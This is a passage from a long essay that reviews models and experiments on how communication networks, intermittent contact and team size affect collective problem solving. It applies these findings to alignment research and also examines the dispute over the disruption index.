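The result also depends on researchers always doing what they think best. Rosenstock and colleagues re-examined a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which eight researchers sometimes try the option that looks worse. The cycle did better when they tried it 5% of the time, and the complete network did better when they tried it 35% of the time. Both differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognise. If researchers explore enough on their own, insulation from results only deprives them of what others have learned, though Kummerfeld and Zollman doubt that researchers have enough reason to explore.

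### Does alignment meet these conditions?

The field is too big to be one of Zollman's small groups, but the group working on a particular question is often much smaller. If only four teams are testing a certain way to catch a deceptive model, and all four read one another's drafts, they could easily be one of the groups that a sparse network helps.

The relevant batches of data are probably small, because only a few companies build the most capable models. A team can put 10,000 questions to a model in an afternoon, but if the team wants to know whether a training method works on models in general, the answers are not 10,000 independent trials. They may be closer to one, since they all come from the same model.

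No one knows whether the options are nearly equal, though rival alignment methods probably differ by more than a tenth of a percentage point. But the size of the difference matters less than how easily researchers can detect it, and a poor test can hide a large difference. Two methods might score about the same on today's models but perform very differently on later ones.

The case for holding back results is therefore strongest for a few teams with weak evidence on a hard question, and weak for the many experiments that another team can repeat in a week. Even in the first case, the field would need to have time for the delay. Zollman recommends sparse communication when accuracy matters above all else and speed does not matter. Many alignment researchers think they must be right within a few years, and the model provides no way to get both accuracy and speed.

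Alignment also differs from the model in ways that don't depend on the numbers. It has no option A whose success rate everyone knows, because nobody has tried the established methods on the systems that matter most. Zollman says a version without this assumption gives similar results. It may matter more that nobody ever joins his groups. Real fields get new members, and one of them may try an abandoned idea out of curiosity or ignorance. This makes permanent mistakes less likely, though perhaps not by much if newcomers spend their first months learning from mentors which ideas to avoid.

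Changing the model's structure can matter as much as changing its numbers. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* describes a version of Zollman's later model with different assumptions about what makes a theory successful, how scientists interact and how they choose what to work on. According to the paper, whether and how much connectedness affects a community's efficiency depends heavily on context.

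*Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) reports experiments with AI agents, which are less simple than the researchers in these models. Groups of agents discussed problems through five patterns of links, including a ring and a fully connected network. The agents, tasks and first answers were the same for each pattern. Answers became less varied in every pattern, but at different speeds, and whether discussion helped depended partly on which agents had the most influence.

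*The duality of connectivity* also provides some evidence from real scientists. It compares networks of scientific collaborators by algebraic connectivity, a number that is zero when a network is in separate pieces and rises as the network becomes harder to split. Disruptive work was most common at a moderate level of 0.174, which fits the idea that a field can have too many links or too few. But it would be rash to use this result to tell an alignment researcher how many people to talk to, because the figure does not translate into a number of colleagues, collaborators differ from people who merely read each other's papers, and disruption is a weak guide to originality.

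### When results are not clear successes or failures

In Zollman's model, everyone who sees four successes in ten trials agrees that there were four. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that scientific evidence is often less straightforward. If an AI model passes a test for deception, one alignment researcher may count this as a success while another suspects that the model recognised the test. Researchers might share the raw result, how confident they are, or only a verdict, and which of these they share makes a considerable difference.

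*Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad, 2025) compares these kinds of communication in one simulation. Ten simulated researchers spent 100 rounds gathering evidence about a true hypothesis. Assaad worked out what they would believe if they kept their evidence to themselves, shared it, averaged their beliefs with their neighbours' or told their neighbours only "yes" or "no". When they interpreted the evidence correctly, those who shared it were the most accurate, followed by those who averaged their beliefs, those who kept silent and those who said only "yes" or "no". Researchers in the last group sometimes all became certain of the wrong answer.

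Verdicts did so badly because the researchers treated each one as a new piece of evidence. Someone with eight neighbours hears eight verdicts a round but makes only one observation. If the first few observations happen to be unfavourable, the neighbours say "no", which leads others to say "no", and soon nobody's own evidence can outweigh the verdicts they hear. This is a simple form of deference. Something similar could happen on a forum if people took fifty upvotes as fifty separate judgements when earlier votes had swayed most of the voters.

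Assaad does not refute Zollman, because the researchers in Assaad's model receive new evidence each round whatever they believe, so they can't abandon a good option and never learn about it again. But the comparison suggests that a researcher who wants some insulation should usually start by ignoring other people's verdicts while still reading their data. It also suggests that posting "I'm 60% sure, and here is why" is much better than posting "this won't work".

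The one important exception came when Assaad also gave the researchers small random biases in how they read evidence, some favourable to the hypothesis and some unfavourable. Sharing weak evidence then did worse than sharing nothing. Suppose a favourable result should multiply the odds by 1.04, but a sceptical reader discounts every result by about 10%. For her it multiplies the odds by 0.94, so even favourable results lower her confidence in the hypothesis, and she becomes more wrong as she reads more of them. Averaging beliefs did best here because the biases partly cancelled out, which would not happen in a community whose members all lean the same way. This result is worrying for alignment, where evidence is often weak and people start with strong views.

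Researchers may also disagree because they want different things, without anyone being biased. One might want a method that works on this year's models, while another wants a proof that would cover any model. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025) simulates communities whose members judge the same approaches by different standards. These communities did best when members constantly told each other about every approach they had tried, including the ones they thought worthless, because an approach that disappoints one person may suit another.

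They give the history of photosynthesis as an example. Justus von Liebig proposed a model of it in 1843 to improve crops, and Adolf Baeyer proposed another in 1870 to explain the role of formaldehyde. Later scientists with quite different aims adapted parts of earlier models. In the simulation, though, researchers succeed when they are satisfied by their own standards. An alignment researcher can be satisfied with a method that will fail, so the result supports publishing abandoned ideas more than it supports treating every standard as equally good.

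### Other ways to keep ideas alive

Limiting communication is only one way to produce transient diversity. Wu and O'Connor review several others from the same family of models, most of which still let researchers share their findings freely.

One is stubbornness. If Mara had started out 95% sure of B, the two unlucky results would have left her at 79%, and she would have kept testing it. She could have read everything and still given B a fair trial. A stubborn researcher who favours A is less useful, since she learns nothing about B from her own work, but a mixed group may keep testing both options. Mild confirmation bias, the tendency to engage more with evidence that fits what one already believes, works similarly. In simulations by Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor, groups with a little of it did better than groups with none, but groups with a lot of it split into camps that never agreed.

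Distrust between groups can also help. Sina Fazelpour and Daniel Steel simulated two groups that partly discounted each other's results. Moderate distrust improved learning because researchers kept using both options for longer, but very strong distrust did harm. Learning also suffered when simulated researchers distrusted anyone whose beliefs differed from their own, and the disagreement sometimes became permanent. Perhaps this is because people who distrust only another group can still hear dissent within their own. A little suspicion between AI safety and AI ethics researchers might therefore be harmless or even useful, but not if each side ignores unwelcome results.

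In Jingyi Wu's simulations, a small group that read everyone else's results but kept its own private reached the truth more often than the rest. The others had less evidence, so they spent longer trying options that looked poor, and the secretive group learned from their efforts. Wu had companies in mind, and AI companies that read outside research while holding back some of their own match this fairly closely. The same thing happens when a dominant group ignores a marginalised one. The marginalised group still hears everybody and ends up better informed than the dominant group. Wu and O'Connor don't recommend running a field this way.

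In Wu's models, the people who gain are those who learn from others' results while their own are ignored. A researcher who stops reading but keeps publishing is in the opposite position. She may help alignment research by keeping an unpopular idea alive, but she is less likely to learn when she is wrong.

Each of these sources slows agreement, so several together can stop it. Suppose Mara now doubts B as firmly as if she had seen it work in 45% of 5,000 trials. B actually works 55% of the time, and A 50%. She needs to see about 5,000 more trials before B looks as good as A to her, and she won't run them herself because she prefers A. In a complete network where five colleagues each test B 100 times a round, she sees enough trials in ten rounds. In a ring where only one of her two neighbours tests B, it takes fifty rounds. If neither neighbour tests B, she sees no new evidence about it until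 one of them changes their mind, and they may be as stubborn as she is.

Stubbornness and sparse communication can each be useful alone, but together they slow learning, because stubborn researchers need more evidence to change their minds and sparse communication gives them less. Wu and O'Connor note that when Zollman combined the two, his groups learned so slowly that they looked much like groups that would never agree. The variety was no longer transient, and some researchers kept using the worse option indefinitely.

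A deadline can prevent this. Wu and O'Connor mention the Event Horizon Telescope, which produced images of a black hole. Four teams worked on the images separately, with different methods, and then met to compare them. They worked apart to check one another's results, not to keep rival theories alive, but their isolation had a planned end. A researcher who withdraws from the alignment community for good has no planned date for sharing their work.

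For some questions, more variety would be worth the delay. Wu and O'Connor describe a drug that is worse than its rival alone but excellent in combination with another treatment. Doctors would miss this if they stopped studying the drug as soon as it lost the comparison. Alignment may well have methods like that, but the field also has company secrecy, some distrust between neighbouring fields and people who have held the same position for a decade. Where these already keep rival approaches going, the models imply that researchers would do better to share more results, because this could help those who are wrong discover their mistakes.

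## Experiments on how much contact helps groups solve problems

Zollman's simulated researchers only had to learn which of two options was better. Someone designing a real project usually has far more options than she can try. She starts with one design, changes parts of it and keeps the changes that help. Other people's results can save her a lot of work, but they can also lead everyone to the same mediocre design. Researchers have studied this tradeoff in simulations and with real people, and their results conflict.

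### Searching a rugged landscape

Suppose Mara's project can use one of two models, one of two datasets and one of two measures of deception, so there are eight possible designs. Her current design scores 4 out of 10. Changing only the model would lower the score to 3, and changing only the dataset or only the measure would also lower it, so she keeps her design, although changing all three would score 9. Her colleague Tom uses the same dataset and measure but the other model, so he scores 3. Changing his dataset would raise his score to 5, and changing his measure would raise it to 6. In either case, making the other change as well would take him to 9. But if he sees Mara's 4 first and copies her design, he gets stuck at 4 too.

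The possible designs can be pictured as points on a landscape, with better designs higher up. Mara is on a local peak, meaning that no single change improves her design. A rugged landscape has many such peaks. Simulations often use the NK model, which comes from theoretical biology. N is the number of yes-or-no choices in a design, so 20 choices give over a million designs. K controls how much the choices depend on one another. If K is 0, each choice can be made separately and there is only one peak. As K rises, the landscape becomes more rugged.

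*The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) simulated people who search such landscapes and copy more successful neighbours. On complex problems, networks that spread information efficiently, or in which information travelled faster, did better at first but worse in the long run. Poorly connected groups searched more thoroughly before they agreed. Zollman's result is similar, but his groups went wrong because of misleading evidence. In this simulation every score was accurate, and groups went wrong because people gave up designs that they could have improved.

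People can avoid this without hiding their results. In *Better than Best*, Jingyi Wu (2023) gave two communities of 100 simulated researchers the same landscape, starting designs and links. In one, people copied the best design among their neighbours. In the other, they copied a randomly chosen neighbour who was doing better than they were. The second community took longer to agree but ended up with a better design in over 74% of the settings Wu tried, and in all of them if people copied every second round or less often. When they copied every round, someone who quickly improved a mediocre design could win everyone over before a colleague had finished improving a more promising one.

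Adding links made the final designs considerably worse in the community that copied the best, but not in the other. To follow Wu's rule, Mara could read everything and then join the third most promising project while most of her colleagues join the first. But this would put her at a disadvantage. When Wu mixed the two kinds of researcher, those who copied the best did better early on, and everyone reached the same design in the end. Each researcher would therefore prefer that someone else do the exploring.

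### Two experiments with opposite results

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested the effect of separation on 144 students in Montpellier, in 24 groups of six. Each student had 72 attempts to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients. The six starting ingredients allowed 56 remedies. Two of these each unlocked a new ingredient, and each new ingredient led to better remedies along its own path, A or B. After three steps on either path, a student could go further only by combining the third ingredient from A with the third from B.

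In half of the groups, all six students saw one another's remedies and scores after every attempt. The other groups worked as three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts students saw only their partner's work. Each student then made one short visit to another pair.

Six of the twelve fully connected groups reached the third ingredient on path A and four reached it on path B, but none reached it on both. Of the twelve partly connected groups, eleven reached it on path A, eight on path B and seven on both, and all seven went on to combine them. Chance alone would produce a gap of seven to none only about once in 200 experiments, though with so few groups it could still be luck.

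The fully connected groups led at first. But they found their best remedies after an average of 35 attempts, less than halfway through, and made no further progress. In almost 70% of cases, students adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery. Once the whole group had refined one path, the first steps on the other scored too poorly for anyone to want to pursue them.

Separation did not always produce variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs happened to follow the same path. In two groups, pairs started on different paths, but contact led the less successful pairs to switch. Derex and Boyd designed the game so that combining paths was essential, and they made copying unrealistically easy. A student could learn a new ingredient with a click, while a real technique might take months to learn, and a small isolated group might lose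 it when one person leaves. For these reasons they expect a moderate amount of contact to work best outside the laboratory. *Divide and conquer*, a follow-up by Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), also favoured an intermediate level of separation.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had reached the opposite conclusion in 2012, in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*. In 256 web experiments, groups of 16 people searched a map for its most valuable spot. The main peak was hidden among many random bumps where searchers could get stuck. Networks that spread information efficiently did "unambiguously better", although Lazer and Friedman's simulation suggests that sparse networks should do better on such a map.

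An earlier experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, gave more mixed results. Participants guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. Groups did better in networks made up of local cliques when the problem rewarded broad exploration, and in networks with more long-range links when it needed less exploration.

Results from a data science competition also conflict with *Collaborative Learning in Networks*. According to *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, groups with inefficient networks beat those with efficient ones in every trial, on both best solution and average solution quality. Of these tasks, the competition is probably the most like experimental alignment work, though competitors have a score to aim for, which alignment researchers often lack.

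### Taking breaks from contact

The students who worked in pairs were cut off only temporarily, and their late visits were essential to their success. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, studied the timing of contact directly by asking people in groups of three to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Each person had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds. In some groups, members saw one another's previous routes in every round, in others they saw them only every third round, and in the rest they never saw them.

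Groups with intermittent contact found the shortest possible route in 48.3% of trials, groups with no contact in 44.1% and groups with constant contact in 33.3%. The gap between intermittent and constant contact was statistically significant, but the gap between intermittent contact and none was not. But across all attempts, routes were shorter on average with constant or intermittent contact than with none, because people with poor routes could copy better ones.

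More surprisingly, intermittent contact also helped the person already in the lead. A worse route can contain a good stretch that the best route lacks. After two rounds apart, the others had tried more varied routes, so the leader had more good stretches to borrow. Under constant contact, the routes were too similar for this to help much.

Bernstein and colleagues then repeated the experiment, but this time the computer saved each person's best route, which they could reload with a click. People tried 20% to 29% fewer different routes than before, and intermittent contact no longer had an advantage. Success rates were 39.3% with intermittent contact, 39.1% with constant contact and 38.1% with none. This makes it hard to apply the first result to research, because researchers nearly always keep their earlier work. A researcher who spends a month away from her colleagues adjusting last year's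 design may explore no more than if she had stayed in touch.

The experiment also doesn't show how long a researcher should stay away from community discourse. Three rounds took at most two and a half minutes, and nobody knows how that converts into weeks of research. Bernstein and colleagues do not expect breaks to help on every problem. On a smooth landscape there is little need to explore, and on an extremely rugged one even similar solutions can differ so much in quality that borrowing parts of them is pointless.

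### Ideas without a score

In all these tasks, people improved solutions that a computer could score. Research also requires people to come up with ideas. In *Novel idea generation in social networks*, Baten, Aslin and colleagues (2022) asked 312 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick. They recorded the ideas of 24 participants to inspire the other 288, each of whom followed two of six contributors. For each of five objects, these 288 people listed their own ideas for three minutes, saw the ideas of the people they followed, and then had three more minutes to add to their lists. They could then change whom they followed.

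Baten and colleagues altered the displayed follower counts to steer people's choices. When they shifted attention from the two most popular contributors toward the next two, people came up with the most ideas that few others in their group had. When they reversed the counts, so that the weakest contributors looked the most popular, people came up with the fewest such ideas, and their ideas overlapped the most, probably because dull examples led them to the same obvious uses. Spreading attention more evenly produced less variety when it meant listening to people with poor ideas.

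Baten and colleagues counted an idea as rare if no more than two of the 18 people in a group suggested it, so people who follow different contributors can look more original by this measure without having better ideas. The number of rare ideas rose significantly in the middle condition, but they reported no such gain in how varied each person's ideas were. Everyone saw other people's ideas, so the experiment can't show whether working entirely alone would have been better or worse.

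*Effects of network connectivity and functional diversity distribution on human collective ideation* (2025) reports an experiment with 617 university students that compared more and less connected groups. More connections may have improved the students' experience, but did not clearly improve the number, variety or quality of the ideas they produced. If the same is true of alignment researchers, their enjoyment of community discourse is poor evidence that it makes them more original.

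It also mattered who was connected to whom. Groups that placed students with similar backgrounds near one another tended to explore more varied ideas, while groups that mixed backgrounds at random consistently produced the most useful ones. The best way to connect researchers in a field might therefore depend on whether the field wants unusual ideas or good ones. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* found something similar in simulations. Mixing people with different abilities always helped, but mixing people with different knowledge helped only in the short run, because they soon came to know the same things.

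### Why the results differ

The tasks differed in whether people could combine their solutions. The remedy game required it, so groups gained from continuing to develop two paths. People planning a route can also use part of another route, but people searching for the best spot on a map can't combine two locations. Alignment is probably more like the remedy game in this respect. A way to train honest models and a way to catch dishonest ones could well work better together than alone. This is a reason for people to work separately for a while, but they also need to meet afterwards so that someone who knows one method can learn about the other.

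The tasks also differ in how much early choices limit later ones. Derex and Boyd point out that anyone stuck on Mason and Watts's map could escape with a single long jump, since every spot was open from the start. In the remedy game, people had to repeat a path's early steps, at a loss, to reach its later ones. Alignment seems to fall between the two. Mara can change topics whenever she likes, but she might spend six months learning new methods while her former colleagues publish. The more software, training and reputation a field builds around one approach, the harder it is for anyone to leave it.

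People in all the scored tasks quickly learned how well they had done, so the visibility of quality can't explain why Mason and Watts's results differed from the others. But visibility matters a lot for alignment, where nobody can yet test a method on the more capable systems it is meant for. When the real score is hidden, people copy what looks best, which may just be what their colleagues admire. Copying then loses much of its benefit because it no longer reliably moves people to better designs, but it still reduces variety. Insulation also loses some of its benefit, because a group that finds a better design may be unable to convince anyone else that it is better.

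Finally, the effect of contact depends on how people choose what to copy. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) found in simulations that sparse networks did better when people copied their most successful contact, while efficient networks did better when people copied the most common solution among their contacts. Copying the most successful contact can lead everyone to abandon their own work at once for one person's solution, whereas people who copy the most common solution switch only after several others have adopted it.

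Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, question the assumption that people mainly copy. In Lazer and Friedman's simulation, contact can only spread solutions that somebody already has. Akçakır and colleagues show that on rugged landscapes, the best solution found by a group that only copies is worse than the best its members would find working alone. They therefore added a second kind of contact, in which people with different skills tell a colleague what they would try next in the colleague's position. Tom might look at Mara's design and suggest a measure she had not thought of, without asking her to adopt his design.

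A simulation compared groups of 16 people arranged in a line with groups in a fully connected network. The line did better when people only copied one another, and the fully connected network did better when they only helped one another. But groups that only helped left their weaker members behind, because nobody adopted the leader's solution. Helping first and copying later in a fully connected network worked best, producing both a good top solution and a good average.

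This could explain why Mason and Watts found an advantage for efficient networks, but Akçakır and colleagues only simulated the difference. They say that researchers still need to find out when real people copy and when they collaborate. Early in a project, "What would you try next?" is probably a safer question for an alignment researcher to ask colleagues than "What is working for you?", and it would be most useful to ask someone with a different background.

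### Does everything come down to variety?

Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that many of these results have the same explanation. Any mechanism that prolongs transient diversity, they say, will improve the solution a group finally settles on, though the group will take longer to reach it. Sparse networks, intermittent contact, stubbornness and different starting points would all help for this reason. Mistakes also helped in one simulation, where people miscopied parts of their neighbours' solutions and groups found better solutions as the error rate rose to 50%, the highest rate tested.

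The idea applies most clearly to hard problems with well-defined answers, where people share their findings, want the same thing and agree on which solutions are better. Smaldino and colleagues say that real problems often lack these features. Alignment researchers might all want safe AI and still disagree about whether a particular method brings it closer.

Mason and Watts's experiment looks like a counterexample, since efficient networks should have reduced variety and made the groups perform worse. Smaldino and colleagues reply that the people in it kept trying different things even when they were fully connected. In a later study of a similar task, players used contact to avoid searching where their neighbours already had, whereas the simulated people in most models use it only to copy.

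This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the principle harder to test, because one can say that a dense network destroyed variety if it does badly and that people kept variety alive anyway if it does well. Researchers therefore need to measure variety separately from success. Bernstein and colleagues did this by counting the different routes each group tried. Groups with constant contact tried an average of 21.4, groups with intermittent contact 27.5 and groups with no contact 30.5. The least varied groups were also the least successful, which fits the principle. The most varied groups did not do best, but they had no way to combine their routes, so their variety was not transient.

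The results with saved routes fit the "any mechanism" claim less well. Saved routes led groups with constant contact to try about a quarter fewer routes, yet these groups found the shortest route in 39.1% of trials, up from 33.3% without saved routes. The increase may be chance, but a plausible cause is that people explored from better starting points. Variety gives a group more chances to find a good solution, but the value of each chance depends on where people begin. So the claim is probably too strong, though variety does seem to help on many hard problems.

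The players who avoided their neighbours' territory also suggest an alternative to insulation. Mara could read her colleagues' results to find an approach nobody is trying, and then try it. Contact would then make her work less like theirs, if she could resist switching to whichever project currently looked best.

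## Team size and disruptive research

Members of a research team usually see most of one another's work, so a team is a little like the fully connected groups in those experiments. If such groups settle too early on one idea, a funder with money for twenty researchers might get more original work from ten pairs than from one team of twenty. Several sets of researchers have tested this using records of millions of papers. They disagree even about whether small or large teams do better, mainly because they measure originality with the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing its references.

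### The case for small teams

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 and found that larger teams produced less disruptive work.

An earlier version of the paper, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reports that the average disruption percentile fell by 70 for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software as team size rose from one to fifty. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption.

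Scientists who choose to work alone might differ from those who work in teams, so Wu and colleagues also compared papers that the same scientist wrote in teams of different sizes. About two thirds of the difference in disruption remained. They also found, without relying on the disruption index, that small teams drew on older and less popular work, while large teams built on recent successes. But on a measure of novelty based on unusual combinations of cited journals, scores rose as teams grew to eight or ten people and fell only beyond that size.

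Small teams might take more risks for several plausible reasons. James Evans told Physics World that small teams can't compete with large ones at building on previous work, so they have less to lose by trying something else. John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, told The Conversation that a failed gamble by a small team wastes less money and puts fewer careers at stake. Evans wants funders to behave more like venture capitalists than banks. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, he advises them to fund "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts" and expect most to fail.

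### Longer reference lists and late recognition

A fall of 70 percentiles can reflect a very small change in the index, because most papers score so close to zero that a tiny change moves a paper past millions of others. In the 2017 version, each extra team member lowered the same scientist's score by about 0.00018, on a scale from −1 to +1.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference*, explain why the scores are so small. The index mostly compares a paper with its most-cited reference, which in their data typically had 119 times as many citations as the paper. Papers that cite only the reference therefore far outnumber the others in the calculation and keep the score close to zero.

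Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argued in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the apparent advantage of small teams comes partly from changes in how researchers cite. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Longer reference lists push the index toward zero, and teams grew over the same decades. In a study that covers sixty years, the effect of longer lists can therefore be mistaken for an effect of team size.

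Petersen and colleagues tested this using a change at the journal *PNAS*, which in 2011 began offering authors a longer, online-only format alongside the usual one. They compared 18,644 articles across the two formats. Articles in both formats had similar numbers of authors and citations, but the longer ones averaged 57 references instead of 41, and their disruption scores were slightly closer to zero. The difference in references accounted for the whole difference in scores.

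Petersen and colleagues then analysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, taking into account each paper's year, references and citations. Disruption now rose slightly with team size, but teams of 25 scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than teams of two, a difference they described as noise.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that Petersen and colleagues had counted only the citations a paper received in its first five years. Small teams' papers often take longer to attract citations. Using the same statistical model, Lin, Li and Wu also found that larger teams scored higher on disruption after five years, but smaller teams scored higher again when they allowed ten years or more. The same reversal appeared when they followed one set of 676,831 papers from 2005 for five years and then for twenty, so it did not come from comparing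 different papers.

Lingfei Wu had also led the original study, so an independent check is useful. In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025) ran 320 combinations of the two sides' methods on the same 108,322 papers, mostly from the natural sciences and medicine. Small teams were significantly more disruptive in 222 of these analyses, and large teams in 38. Leibel and Bornmann then dropped the versions they found hard to defend, such as those that stopped after five years or did not compare authors with themselves. Small teams came out more disruptive in 58 of the 60 that remained.

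But the advantage was tiny. On average across these 60 analyses, a team of two was ahead of a team of seven by about 5% of a standard deviation. By comparison, authors at the 90th percentile for disruption were ahead of the median author by 30%. Leibel and Bornmann concluded that small and large teams contribute about equally to disruptive work. They also could not rule out that small teams did slightly better because their members worked in countries or institutions that encourage risky research.

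Part of the disagreement is about what a short reference list means. Large teams may cite more because each author wants to include their own papers, in which case adjusting for references removes a bias. But someone with a really new idea may have few sources to cite. Leibel and Bornmann give the example of Hirsch's 2005 paper on the h-index, a measure of a researcher's output and citations. The paper had six references and launched a new line of research. If small teams have more ideas like this, adjusting for references hides part of a real advantage. Leibel and Bornmann did not think anyone could yet say whether to adjust, so they tried both.

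### A reversal in October 2026

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) argue that the original result was largely an artefact of the length of reference lists. They studied 47,134,871 papers published before 2020, each with at least five references and one citation. Larger teams cited more works, and the average disruption score fell steeply as reference lists grew to about 30 works, then levelled off near zero. When Huang and Xie shuffled the citations at random, which destroyed any real disruption, about 85% of the fall remained.

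A small example shows how this happens. Suppose Mara's paper has one reference. Ten later papers cite hers but not the reference, five cite both, and twenty cite only the reference. Her disruption index is

(10 − 5) ÷ (10 + 5 + 20) = 0.14

Now suppose she had also cited a second work. Four of the ten papers that skipped her first reference cite this one, and so do 100 papers that cite neither hers nor her first reference. Only six papers now cite hers alone, nine cite it with at least one of its references, and 120 cite only the references. The index becomes

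(6 − 9) ÷ (6 + 9 + 120) = −0.02

Mara's idea and the papers that cite it are the same, but the index now classes her work as slightly developing instead of disruptive. The second reference reduced her score by turning four papers that had counted in her favour into papers that counted against her, and by adding 100 papers to the bottom of the fraction.

Huang and Xie tried to remove this effect by randomly deleting references from papers by two or more authors until the reference lists for each team size were about as long as those of solo-authored papers. When they recalculated the index, disruption rose with team size. This held whether they counted citations for 2, 5, 10, 20 or 30 years or set no limit, so late recognition of small teams can't explain the result.

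But deleting references may favour larger teams. If Huang and Xie deleted Mara's second reference, her score would go back up to 0.14 even if that work was her main source. A solo author's paper with 20 references keeps all of them, while a team's paper cut from 40 to 20 may lose the ones that mattered most, which can make it look more independent of earlier work than it was. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which sources remain as well as how many, and they present the test as a check on the measure, not as evidence of what causes disruption.

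They also proposed a new measure, the one-reference index. This scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the results. Mara's score against her first reference is still 0.14. Of the 15 papers that cite hers, 11 skip the second reference and four cite it, while 100 others cite only that reference. Her score against it is therefore

(11 − 4) ÷ (11 + 4 + 100) = 0.06

and her average is 0.10. The extra reference still lowers her score a little, but it no longer makes her paper look like a developing one.

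On this measure, average disruption rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It rose with team size in all four broad scientific domains and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s.

### Displacement or popularity?

To validate their index, Huang and Xie tested it on six sets of celebrated papers, including work behind Nobel Prizes, the Turing Award in computer science and the Lasker Awards in medicine. Depending on the set, a random celebrated paper outscored a random ordinary one 94% to 98% of the time. With the original index, this happened only 26% to 79% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

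However, a paper can win a prize without displacing anything, and plain citation counts did about as well in Zhou and colleagues' test on honoured papers. Huang and Xie found that the number of references couldn't explain their success, but they did not report the same check for the number of citations.

That check is worth having because the formula can favor popular papers. Suppose 1,000 papers cite Mara's work, and 100 of them also cite one of her references, which nobody else cites. Her score against that reference is (900 − 100) ÷ 1,000, or 0.8. Tom's paper has ten citations, none from papers that also cite his reference, but 100 other papers cite that reference, so his score is 10 ÷ 110, or 0.09. Mara scores far higher because her paper is more popular, even though some of her readers still use her source and none of Tom's use his.

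Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) describe a general version of this problem in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. A paper can have a negative score against a reference only if more than half of the works citing the paper also cite that reference. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper can therefore never produce a negative score. Most reference lists include many little-known works, so a famous paper gets many positive scores almost automatically.

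They give the example of a Nobel Prize-winning 1995 paper by Davis and colleagues. It reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an extremely cold state of matter, from sodium. Another team had just made the first such condensate, from rubidium, so Davis and colleagues were extending a discovery. Their paper scores −0.55 on the original index but +0.61 on the one-reference index. It scores −0.59 against the rubidium paper and +0.96 against an older paper on an optical trap that has only about 150 citations. The one-reference index counts both scores equally.

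The example is fairly typical. Of 511 Nobel papers that Lin, Yang and Wu examined, 107 had negative scores on the original index, and 106 of those became positive on the new one. This is a serious weakness in a measure meant to distinguish papers that replace old work from papers that extend it. Huang and Xie also describe a version that gives highly cited references more weight, which might handle such cases better, but they use the equally weighted version for their main results.

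Large teams' papers tend to get more citations, so their higher scores may partly reflect popularity. Comparing small and large teams whose papers have the same number of citations would test this, but Huang and Xie do not report such a comparison. Longer reference lists may also contribute. Lin, Yang and Wu found that among papers by teams of the same size, those with more references scored higher on the one-reference index. Huang and Xie found a similar rise across much of the range of list lengths. They say that their index removes the automatic penalty for long lists but not every link between a list's length and the score.

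Prizes are not much better evidence for the original index. Kim and colleagues found that the index did not significantly help to identify Nobel papers once they took citations into account. Lin, Yang and Wu found that its success rate rose from 0.78 to 0.89 when they used only a score's distance from zero, ignoring its sign. They reasonably conclude that a measure does well on prize tests if it finds important papers, whatever kind of importance those papers have.

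Researchers disagree on how many Nobel papers the original index counts as disruptive. Lin, Yang and Wu found negative scores for only 21% of them, whereas *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) reports that a majority are negative, with a few exceptionally disruptive papers pulling up the average. High citation counts don't settle the disagreement, because Li, Livan and Righi (2023), in *Breaking down the relationship between academic impact and scientific disruption*, found that although highly disruptive papers tend to be well cited, highly cited papers are not especially disruptive.

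Lin, Yang and Wu also compared team sizes without deleting any references. In a sample of 9.4 million articles, they compared papers with the same number of references, such as 20, 30 or 40. Papers by teams, especially teams of ten or more, were more likely than papers by solo authors to fall in the lowest 5% on the original index. This is good evidence that large teams more often produce work that strongly develops earlier ideas. But it doesn't show that they produce disruptive work less often, since they could have more papers at both ends of the scale.

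Lin, Yang and Wu also dispute that the bias exists. For a given team size, they found no consistent relationship between the length of the reference list and the original index. This finding is hard to reconcile with the *PNAS* comparison and the shuffled citations, which came from two separate groups. It seems likely that reference lists distort the original index and that Huang and Xie's replacement has its own distortion.

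Even if larger teams turn out to be more disruptive, adding people to a team might not make it more disruptive. Huang and Xie do not interpret their result as causal. Large teams may have better equipment, more kinds of expertise or different topics, and promising projects may attract more collaborators. Similarly, if a new idea usually starts with one or two people and attracts more people only after it works, small teams will look more disruptive even if their size contributed nothing.

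### Patents and software

Huang and Xie limit their conclusion to scientific publications, so it does not change the results on patents and software, which were already less secure than the results on papers.

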